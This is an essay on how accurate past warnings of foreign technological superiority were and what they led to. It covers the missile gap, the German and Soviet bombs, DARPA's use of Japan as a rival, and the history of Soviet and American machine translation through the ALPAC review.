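# Past warnings that a foreign rival was ahead in AI: how accurate they were and what they caused

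## What a warning of foreign superiority claims, and how to test it

A superiority warning is a claim by an official, scientist or company that a rival country is ahead in some technology, or soon will be, combined with a call for a response. Americans and Europeans have heard such warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies since the 1950s. The supposed leader was first the Soviet Union, then Japan in the 1980s, and in recent years China.

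In 1983 Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, wanted Congress to fund a large programme in machine intelligence. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, though *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) reports that he had gone to Japan and come back thinking it was far behind. Congress approved the programme. Whether Japan was ahead is a separate question from whether the alarm about Japan produced the money.

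### The four parts of a warning

A full warning makes three claims and proposes a remedy, which is usually the reason for making them. The level claim is about where the rival stands now, the trajectory claim is about where it will stand by a later date, and the consequence claim is about what the home country will lose if it does nothing.

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell Donald Trump that America must win "the AI War". As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes it, a letter linked to the advertisement had most of the parts of such a warning: China's surging abilities, the risk of America falling behind, and a five-point plan.

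Scholars who study warnings about wars divide them in much the same way. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes these warnings as a varying mix of claims about knowledge, relevance and action. Claims about level and trajectory are both knowledge claims, but they are worth separating because a measurement can settle a claim about level, while a claim about trajectory needs a forecast.

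Any part of a warning can be right while the others are wrong. A rival may be well behind but catching up fast, ahead but about to stall, or leading in something that turns out not to matter much. Even when all three factual claims are true, the proposed remedy may not follow from them, or may not work. Competition with China, for example, has been used to argue for opposite remedies. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has cited the Chinese threat to argue for tighter limits on exports of advanced chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

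The political scientist Charles Glaser uses the term "suboptimal arming" for a state's decision to build up when it is poorly matched to the state's actual security situation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* uses the term too, but adds that some "sprints" for a new weapon were neither suboptimal nor dangerous, even though the government was wrong about its rival.

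Trajectory claims are easy to misread because an honest forecast is a range. During the Cold War, the US government's National Intelligence Estimates gave both a median case and a worst case for Soviet forces. Pessimistic officials in Washington tended to treat the worst case as the probable one, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. The range itself can also be badly wrong. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* records that during the "missile gap" scare, US Air Force intelligence in late 1957 expected 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960, but the Soviet Union had deployed only two by the end of that year.

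### Testing accuracy

Readers can test whether a warning was accurate by checking what evidence the warner had, what independent observers said at the time, what the rival had achieved by the date the warner named, and whether the warning used the measure that came to matter.

An analyst can learn a good deal about a rival's machine by running it on problems of the analyst's own choosing. An analyst who only watches a demonstration learns less, and one who only reads the rival government's plan learns mainly what that government hopes for.

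Missy Cummings, then an engineering professor at Duke University, argued in a 2020 essay for Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* that even a demonstration of superior AI may be faked. During the Cold War, anyone could see warships at sea or in foreign ports. AI is software, and a spectator often cannot tell whether the results come from a program or from hidden staff, a deception Cummings calls "Wizard of Oz". Companies had already tried this, with people posing as calendar-scheduling chatbots and call-centre workers standing in for transcription software. A government could do the same, and its rivals might then spend heavily to match an ability that nobody has. Cummings also noticed that people judge who has the best AI partly by who spends the most on it, so a country can appear to lead even when its expensive projects fail.

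This difficulty has eased for models whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a sceptic can run them on fresh questions. It remains for military systems and anything a laboratory keeps private.

Comparing a warning with what independent observers thought at the time guards against judging it by hindsight. A warning that proved false may still have been a reasonable reading of the evidence. But that defence fails if several people with no programme to promote had already examined the same rival and concluded that it was behind.

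Many forecasts are too vague to check against the outcome. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored about six years of forecasts from one government intelligence unit. About a fifth of the forecasts with a numerical probability had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analysts had not defined the event clearly enough. These analysts were professionals trying to be specific, and "ahead in AI" is much vaguer than anything they are likely to have written.

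The accuracy of a warning depends on what is being measured, as warnings about Soviet missiles in the 1970s show. The Soviet Union largely reached strategic parity with the United States in that decade, so people who warned of a build-up were right to that extent. Many of them also warned of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet first strike could destroy America's land-based missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that no such window existed, because the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do. In AI, the possible measures include test scores, research papers, chips, sales and use in factories, and a country can easily lead on one and trail on another.

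### Warnings that defeat themselves

A warning is self-defeating if it prompts a response that prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose someone warns that a rival will lead within ten years, the government doubles its research budget, and ten years later the rival is not in the lead. The person who gave the warning can say that it worked, and the outcome alone cannot show that it was wrong.

Philosophers have studied how a prediction can make itself false. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes the standard example from the philosopher Buck. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, and growers who believe the forecast switch so much land to other uses that the glut never comes. Buck's conditions for such a case include that people believed the prediction and acted on it, and that its truth depended on whether the forecaster made it public.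 Harel adds that a prediction can defeat itself only relative to how particular people react to it.

That addition is useful here because a superiority warning is about work done by people other than its audience. The growers who hear a wheat forecast also grow the wheat, whereas Americans hear warnings about the work of engineers in Tokyo or Beijing.

One way around this problem is to judge the rival against its own published plan. If a foreign ministry promises a certain machine in ten years and its engineers do not build it, extra US research funding is unlikely to be the reason. This method can mislead, since a government may publish an unambitious plan and meet it without being ahead of anyone. The other way is to ask whether the response could have affected the rival's result at all. Grants to domestic universities can't make a foreign computer project fail, but export controls or hiring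 away the rival's engineers might well slow it down.

Spending at home can still change the gap between the two countries by speeding up the home side. The excuse therefore applies to a claim that the rival will be *ahead of us*, but much less to a claim that the rival will build a given machine by a given year. To test a claim that the rival will be ahead, one has to estimate how far the home country would have got without the extra effort.

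A warning can also bring about the race it describes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind the Transformer article, calls the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and the article raises the concern that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If talk of a race led China to start one, that would not show that the original warning was true when it was made.

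### The warnings nobody remembers

People tend to write more about false alarms than about correct warnings, because when a government acts on a correct warning in time, nothing happens. The well-known cases are therefore a skewed sample. *The Intelligence of Stupidity* (Chan, 1979) makes a related point about studies of surprise attacks, arguing that looking back at past failures introduces important biases and that readers should treat the resulting explanations with caution.

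The distortion can run either way, depending on who picks the examples. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter tried to show that US intelligence consistently underestimated Soviet strength. The article in The New York Review of Books argued the opposite, that the experts usually overestimated the danger and that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the estimated worst case. Deciding between them would take more than a few vivid examples. It would take a full count of four kinds of case: threats that someone warned of and that came, alarms that proved false, threats that came without a warning, and occasions when analysts rightly saw no threat. The third kind is the easiest to forget, but it matters because a country that never raised a false alarm may have missed real threats by not watching for them.

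Mandel and Barnes took all 1,514 usable forecasts from their intelligence unit, each with a probability attached, and had experts establish what happened. If a probability above 50% counts as a prediction that the event would occur, and one below 50% as a prediction that it would not, 94% of the forecasts were correct. They also computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The unit scored 0.074, and including the ambiguous cases raised this only to 0.090.

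Those analysts were writing policy-neutral assessments, so we can't use their record to judge the accuracy of people campaigning for a budget. It does show that forecasts can be scored for accuracy. Yet *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy. Mandel and Barnes argue that agencies that don't keep score play "accountability ping-pong", tolerating more false alarms after a missed threat and more misses after a false alarm.

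### Testing what a warning caused

A warning may change a great deal or nothing, whether or not it is true, so its effects need a separate test from its accuracy. A historian can run this test from documents too, by checking whether officials had planned the policy before the warning, whether the people who wrote the policy cited the rival, and whether places that heard the same warning acted differently.

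Comparing dates is a large part of testing what a warning caused. If a ministry had a draft and a budget line two years before anyone mentioned the rival, the warning cannot have created the policy, though it may have expanded it or sped it up. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* argues for this kind of finer measurement rather than asking only whether a warning led to effective preventive action.

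Citing a foreign rival is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. Cooper cited Japan to Congress without believing in the threat, so the citation is evidence of what moved Congress but little evidence of DARPA's own motives. By Transformer's count, OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every policy proposal, including one to roll back copyright restrictions on training data, which an AI company would presumably want even without China. Private letters and early drafts are better evidence of motive than testimony because their writers had less reason to choose arguments for an audience.

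Comparing governments is the best way to check whether a warning caused a government to act, but also the hardest. If two governments read the same alarming reports and only one spent money, something besides the warning made the difference. But there are never many governments to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

### An invented example

Northland and Southland are imaginary countries. In year 0, a Northland official warns that Southland has caught up in automatic speech recognition, will lead by year 5, and will then take most of a telephone market worth $10 billion a year. The official asks for a $400 million national laboratory and gets it. Error here means the share of words a machine gets wrong on a standard test.

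| | Year 0 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Northland's error | 20% | 8% |
| Southland's error | 30% | 15% |
| Southland's own target | – | 10% |
| Southland's share of telephone sales | 25% | 55% |

The level claim was false. Northland's machines had reached a 30% error rate three years earlier, so Southland was three years behind. The official had relied on a demonstration in which the hosts chose the sentences. Better evidence was available. Of ten visiting engineers who tried their own sentences, eight had estimated that Southland was two to four years behind.

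The trajectory claim also failed on error rates. Southland reached 15% in year 5, and Northland had reached it in year 2, so Southland was still three years behind. The laboratory helped Northland, but it had no way of slowing Southland's engineers, who missed their own target of 10%. Northland would have kept its lead even without the laboratory. Northland's error rate had been falling by 12% a year before the warning, and at that pace it would have reached 20 × 0.88⁵, or about 10.6%, by year 5, which is still below Southland's 15%. The official therefore cannot claim that the warning prevented the outcome it predicted.

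Yet the claim about consequences came true. Southland's telephones recognised fewer words than Northland's but cost half as much, and buyers preferred them. Southland gained 30 percentage points of the market, worth $3 billion a year, while Northland's laboratory was perfecting accuracy. The official correctly predicted the loss but misjudged how it would happen, and the remedy addressed the wrong problem.

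This one affair is weak evidence of how reliable Northland's warnings are in general. Suppose its archives hold ten warnings about Southland's technology over twenty years, of which four came true, and Southland also took the lead three times without any warning. Then six of the ten warnings were false, but Northland still had warning of four of the seven real threats.

The last thing to check is how much of the spending the warning caused. Northland's ministry had drafted a plan for a $250 million laboratory the year before the warning, and the legislature added the other $150 million in an amendment that named Southland. The warning can therefore account for at most $150 million of the $400 million. The government of a third country, Westland, read the same reports but had no such plan and spent nothing, which suggests that even the $150 million depended on Northland having a plan ready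 to enlarge.

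## Bombs, bombers and missiles, 1939–1961

People who debate an AI race often draw on the history of nuclear weapons. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* objects that the original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, led to an arms race and to the Cuban missile crisis, in which John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Other sceptics cite the "missile gap", and some have compared it with warnings about China. These older cases have dated forecasts and known outcomes, so we can check them more closely than warnings about AI.

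### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on it. Neither man had seen a German weapons programme, and their evidence was indirect. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. They feared that Germany could get the bomb first and that Hitler would then have the only one.

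Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, according to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's article on arms races in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers. The United States was only then beginning to spend heavily, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was taking 0.4% of American national output.

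The response to the warning does not explain why it proved wrong. Hitler did not know about the American project, so it can't have deterred him, and it was only in 1943 that Allied saboteurs crippled the Norwegian plant that supplied German researchers with heavy water.

The Americans did not know about Hitler's decision either. Late in 1944, Allied scientists following the armies through France found German papers in Strasbourg that showed how little Germany had done toward a bomb. At about the same time, a British colleague told Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, that there was no German bomb to deter, and Rotblat resigned. No other scientist left for that reason. The laboratory was by then close to a working weapon, and the country was still fighting Japan. The German threat explains why the project began, but not the last months of work or the decision to bomb two Japanese cities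 after Germany had surrendered.

### The Soviet bomb came early

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. CIA analysts thought mid-1950 was the earliest date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 the most likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped, and Belfield and Ruhl argue that Soviet scientists could not have moved so fast if they had had no American research to steal.

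Some officials still doubted that the Soviet test had happened. Keith Brewer, who headed the US Navy's intelligence office, doubted it for years. He had worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory during the war and could not accept that another country had the talent to repeat what Oak Ridge's staff had done. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a volume from the CIA and the Kennedy Library.

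Having missed one threat, most agencies now exaggerated the next, a swing that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers named "accountability ping-pong". In August 1950 the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff notes in Haines and Leggett's *Watching the Bear* that it had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. The agencies also forecast 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954, and the policy paper NSC 68 called 1954 the year of greatest danger. CIA analysts had argued in April 1950 that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack, but they dropped the argument within two months under pressure from the other agencies.

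### Five hundred bombers become five hundred missiles

The next alarm grew out of an air show. On 13 July 1955 American attachés in Moscow watched 28 of the new Bison bombers fly past. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate allowed that within four or five years the Soviet Union might have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

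According to Kaplan, the analysts reached their figure by working out the floor space of the Bison factory, then assuming two shifts of workers, steadily rising efficiency and a second factory that nobody had seen. They had also calculated that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy its likely American targets. Their figure looked right to them because they took for granted that Soviet leaders wanted to do this.

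CIA economists used the numbers on the aircraft's tails to show that the estimate was too high. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, whereas the Air Force had assumed ten. According to Garthoff, the estimates of 1955 to 1957 had projected as many as 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers. Some analysts later suspected that the same Bisons had flown past the attachés twice, though nobody has confirmed this.

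The dispute was still going on when the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The agencies then cut their bomber forecasts, but according to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. In November the official estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner in a crash programme. CIA and Air Force analysts agreed on this without any solid evidence. The shock made the forecasts worse, since estimates from before Sputnik had put the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was roughly correct.

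### Counting tests

Doubts about the missile forecast began with the number of test flights. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, a well-connected former Air Force colonel, told Senator Stuart Symington that the true number was much higher and that CIA staff were misleading their own director, Allen Dulles. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM and stood to gain from a large Soviet programme. Dulles asked an interagency committee to investigate, and it found no support for the claim. The committee suggested that Lanphier's sources had also counted shorter-range missiles.

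Lanphier reasonably replied that, in Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country that had flown six could not be about to deploy hundreds. Either the test count or the forecast had to be wrong, and he blamed the test count. Over the next several months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

In August 1959 a panel of outside experts reached a similar view. It had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests since its last meeting but learned of only 15. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", not a crash effort, but still thought that the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

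The agencies kept lowering their forecasts for mid-1961 as the date approached:

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of the range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | with the majority |
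| Later count | 4 | | |

The first row counts missiles. The others count launchers, which matter more because a missile without a launcher is of little immediate use. The figures for August 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later count, given in Bird and Bird's volume, comes from the CIA's analysis of the whole Soviet programme in the 1960s. Sources disagree slightly about the number for 1960, which may have been only two.

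The disagreement was at its worst in August 1960. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the declassified text of that month's estimate, contains three projections for mid-1963: 400 launchers from the CIA's director, 700 from the Air Force, and 200 from the Army and Navy. The agencies admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch site. The Army's intelligence chief objected that this failure to identify sites was itself evidence, and that treating it as a mere lack of evidence had led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

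The Army had a strong case. CIA analysts had estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, which would be hard to hide. A working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the known test range. The Air Force answered that the search was missing things. The intelligence staff of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers, went further and claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a theory that no failed search could refute.

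According to Kaplan, few people took the Army and Navy seriously, partly because both competed with the Air Force for money and so stood to gain from a low estimate of Soviet missiles. The Navy had also lost credibility by doubting the Soviet atomic bomb. The Army and Navy were much nearer the truth about missiles, but their forecast of 50 was still more than twelve times the actual number.

### What the 1961 estimate actually said

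Better photographs settled the argument. The U-2 spy plane had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and its flights over the country ended on 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down Gary Powers while he was looking for ICBM sites. That August, the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable coverage than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, called the missile gap a hoax that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged. By that summer, satellite photographs had shown that many of the suspected sites were empty.

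The declassified 1961 estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), dated 21 September, gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the Air Force, later wrote that it gave the Soviet Union "exactly four" ICBMs against about forty American ones, and Belfield and Ruhl repeat this claim. The figure of four appears instead in the October 1963 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), which describes deployment of the first-generation missile as limited to four launchers at one complex.

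Ellsberg was right about the real balance but wrong about what the agencies had established at the time. With forty American missiles, the September range implied an American lead between 1.6 to 1 and 4 to 1. The ten-to-one lead he describes became clear only afterwards.

The September estimate also explained why the force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the analysts inferred that around 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one. They now forecast 75 to 125 ICBM launchers for mid-1963, and the later count was 91. Most of the Soviet Union's large missile force in 1961 faced Europe. The same estimate listed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, nearly all of them useless against the United States.

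### Sputnik and the founding of ARPA

The Sputnik scare was more accurate than the missile gap claim. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, and its rocket was powerful. The mistake was treating one rocket as evidence of hundreds of deployed weapons.

The response went beyond missiles. In February 1958 the Eisenhower administration set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) to keep the Defense Department from being surprised again by a rival's technology. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act that year, which funded loans and fellowships for students, and the National Science Foundation's budget more than tripled in a year, to $134 million. ARPA later paid for much of the early American research in AI, when there were also warnings about Soviet computing. The alarm therefore led to funding for a good deal of useful science.

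### Missile orders, secrecy and accidents

The American ICBM programme began before the missile-gap alarm, which plausibly made it bigger and faster. When the 500-missile estimate appeared in November 1957, the United States already planned to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Bird and Bird credit the Soviet successes of 1957 with starting or speeding up about a dozen American programmes for strategic attack.

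The correction does not seem to have shrunk the build-up, which suggests that fear of a Soviet lead was not the main reason for it. According to a history posted by the website Weapons and Warfare, Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether the planned force rested on an exaggerated estimate and whether it might provoke a larger Soviet force, but he had little success. In November 1961, two months after the September estimate, the administration set the number of ICBMs at 1,200.

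The false estimates may have shaped that decision by fixing everyone's idea of a reasonable number, an idea that outlasted the estimates themselves. Or there may always have been other reasons for the number, including the Air Force's ambitions and Kennedy's promises in the 1960 election. Gresham writes in a military history magazine that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wanted the new American force to match the size of the Soviet one and had to depend on inflated estimates. This gives some support to the first explanation. Nobody has shown how many of the missiles were built because of the supposed gap.

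Belfield and Ruhl also blame secrecy, since officials hid the real state of the Soviet force for years. The full estimate stayed secret, but the columnist Joseph Alsop reported its main finding in *The Washington Post* on 25 September 1961, four days after the estimate's date. Alsop, who had helped promote the missile gap, wrote that the maximum was now "well under 50".

Secrecy did more damage before the missile estimates were corrected than afterwards. Senators who attacked President Eisenhower over the missile gap did not know about the U-2 flights or how far the agencies disagreed. After 1958 the strategists at RAND received their estimates only from the Air Force. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, unaware that some agencies expected 50. Eisenhower had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened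 to the earlier bomber gap, and Goodpaster traced it to false assumptions about factories and production rates. This made Eisenhower more confident in resisting the missile scare, but he could not tell his critics about the secret evidence he relied on.

Fear for the safety of SAC's bombers also led to accidents. To keep Soviet missiles from destroying the bombers on the ground, the Air Force spread them over more bases and kept some in the air with nuclear weapons aboard. In January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Another collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and a third crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. No bomb produced a nuclear explosion, but the last two accidents scattered plutonium, and the Air Force stopped its routine flights with nuclear weapons after Thule.

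The missile gap scare may help to explain why the airborne alert began, but not why it lasted until 1968. The crashes at Palomares and Thule came more than four years after the intelligence agencies had dropped the claim that there was a gap. Concern about the bombers' vulnerability also predated the scare, as Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND had warned of it before Sputnik. According to Kaplan, the Air Force took up only the parts of their advice that suited it. It resisted underground shelters but accepted constant flying, which wore out aircraft and so strengthened the case for new ones.

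### Mistaken sprints or reasonable insurance

Belfield and Ruhl call both the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up mistaken sprints. In each case, talented people believed they were racing a dictatorship that had in fact decided not to race. Their efforts brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner, and several of them, including Einstein, Szilard and Ellsberg, came to regret their part. Belfield and Ruhl argue that better intelligence could have delayed the weapons and saved money.

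But people have to act on what they know at the time. Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would have cost the United States only one year's national output. Spending 0.4% of a year's output would then have been worthwhile if it removed a risk of just 1 in 250. Nobody in 1942 could honestly have put the risk that low, and Belfield and Ruhl themselves accept that the scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb that year.

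This defence weakens as evidence accumulates. It applies very well to Szilard in 1939, but rather poorly to the Manhattan Project by early 1945. On missiles, it is fair to the analysts of late 1957, who had just seen two Soviet successes and very little else. By August 1960 they had seen three years of sparse Soviet testing and fruitless searches, and the Army was telling them what that evidence meant.

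According to Garthoff, the worst-case estimates rested on the idea that an underestimate might bring disaster, while an overestimate would bring only too much insurance. But he points out in Haines and Leggett that the analysts almost never considered that Soviet forces might be growing partly in response to American ones. If they were, the extra American missiles would have led the Soviet Union to build more missiles as well.

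American deployments may have contributed to the later Soviet build-up. The Soviet ICBM force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, then grew quickly, and in 1971 it reached the 1,450 that the Air Force had predicted for 1966. This time the analysts had guessed too low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that analysts in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments. That makes American influence plausible but does not prove it. In September 1961 the agencies already believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as they could get them.

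## Soviet machine translation and cybernetics, 1954–1970

During the missile gap scare, Congress heard the first warnings that a rival was ahead in a branch of AI, machine translation. A more dramatic warning, about cybernetics, reached President Kennedy in 1962. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and Soviet scientists did their AI research under that name.

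### What Congress heard in 1960

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the press covered the demonstration widely. According to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), Soviet scientists began their own research in 1955. Early in 1956 they announced that they had built on the American results and gone beyond them. The Soviet programme that worried Americans in 1960 therefore began as a response to an American demonstration.

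The CIA sent Paul Borel to the committee's hearings in May 1960. In his prepared statement, *Machine Translation* (1960), Borel said that the Soviet programme "considerably exceeds our own in scope and size". He called its theoretical work very good, but said Soviet researchers had too little computer time to put much of it into practice. The committee's report adds that the Soviet effort was "going ahead much more rapidly", at more than 80 institutions. Those lines are not in Borel's prepared text, so he may have said them in answer to a question.

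Leon Dostert, who ran the Georgetown project, thought Borel had understated the Soviet lead. He put the Soviet workforce at 700 to 1,000 specialists, working on about 50 languages, and said there were signs that the system already worked for some of them. Like Lanphier on missiles, Dostert had something to gain. The CIA had paid for all of his project's work in the previous year, and he was proposing a national academy of language sciences with a budget of about $15 million a year. Federal agencies together were then spending $2.1 million a year on machine translation research.

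Nearly all of this evidence was about the size of the Soviet effort rather than its results. The committee itself noted that Soviet papers mentioned few experiments with computers. Dostert had also passed on a paper by Andreyev, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who wrote that applied linguistics in his country still lagged behind other sciences.

Edward Feigenbaum, a young American AI researcher at Berkeley who would later warn about Japan, visited that summer. *Soviet Cybernetics and Computer Sciences, 1960*, his account of the trip, shows that some of the 80 institutions can't have amounted to much. In Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, one institute had six people working on translation from Russian into Georgian, and a computing centre a few blocks away was planning a separate project. In Yerevan a team of twelve was turning Armenian sentences into strings of numbers, and Feigenbaum judged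 that they had not got far. A Moscow institute had been refused a computer for its translation department. The number of institutions was therefore a poor measure of Soviet work, but Feigenbaum did not manage to see the better-known group in Leningrad, so his account does not show how good the best of that work was.

### What the warning did to the budget

The Soviet Union was the main reason for the American machine translation programme, though mostly because it published so much. The CIA estimated that Soviet scientists and engineers produced 780 million words a year, of which Americans were translating 53 million. Borel gave seven reasons for wanting machine translation, including speed and the chance to sell cheap American publications in poor countries, but matching the Soviet translation programme was not among them. The CIA had become interested in machine translation in 1951, four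 years before Soviet research began.

The committee called the research "a must" and saw considerable merit in Dostert's academy, but it did not mention the Soviet programme in any of its thirteen conclusions, and in one it said that the agencies apparently had enough money already.

Spending barely changed. The agencies had told the committee that they planned to spend $3.2 million in the following year, up by half. The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to a later review, lists only about $2.2 million in spending for that year. The Air Force, the largest backer, cut its spending by a third. The CIA more than doubled its support for Georgetown, to $439,000, but it had proposed $922,000. If the testimony about Soviet progress increased spending at all, the effect was too small to show in the total.

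### The 1966 review

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, also acting for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The following April the academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. By ALPAC's count the government had spent $19.8 million on machine translation and closely related work. The Defense Department had provided $11.9 million, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million.

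ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), accepted two reasons for an agency to fund machine translation. The work could be good science with some relevance to the agency's mission, or it could promise an early practical benefit, such as lower costs. ALPAC thought the agencies had mostly been paying for the practical benefit, so it asked whether anyone needed machine translation and whether the machines translated well.

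ALPAC found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation bureau, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The US Employment Service in Washington had some 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. English was already the main language of science, and studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. ALPAC concluded that all the Soviet literature for which there was any obvious demand was already being translated. It had found no intelligence organisation asking for more money for human translators.

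To judge translation quality, ALPAC drew on an experiment by the American Institutes for Research. Readers worked through Russian scientific documents in three versions: a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force's machine, and the same output corrected by a human editor. The table shows how readers of the machine versions did compared with readers of the human translation.

| Version | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
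|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The raw output had some use, but editing improved it less than one might hope and removed most of the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words and took 109 days on average. Human contractors charged $33. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, promised 50 pages in 15 days, and produced text that expert readers preferred.

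ALPAC also printed samples from four systems that had translated the same article on space biology. One system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The committee noted that the 1954 demonstration's output was easier to read than any of these because its sentences were simple or specially selected. The demonstration, which had helped to start both countries' programmes, was therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on ordinary text.

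Some users disagreed with ALPAC's verdict. Scientists at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory were reading unedited machine translations and liked getting them quickly. The head of the Georgetown project predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years. ALPAC had conceded that nobody could rule out a sudden success, but it saw no immediate or predictable prospect of one.

Funding had begun to fall before the committee met. The Air Force's spending dropped from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. It jumped to $2 million in 1964, the year the Air Force's translation system became fully operational, and fell back to $680,000 in 1965. The CIA's last grant to Georgetown ran out in March 1963. ALPAC's report gave the agencies a reason not to restore funding, and by early 1967 only a few American institutions still had projects. The academy was worried enough about the side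 effects to forward Pierce's plea for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language.

The main text of the report contains no assessment of the Soviet translation programme. Congress had heard six years earlier that the Soviet Union was ahead, but the committee that did most to end American funding evidently did not think the question worth discussing.

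### "We are finished"

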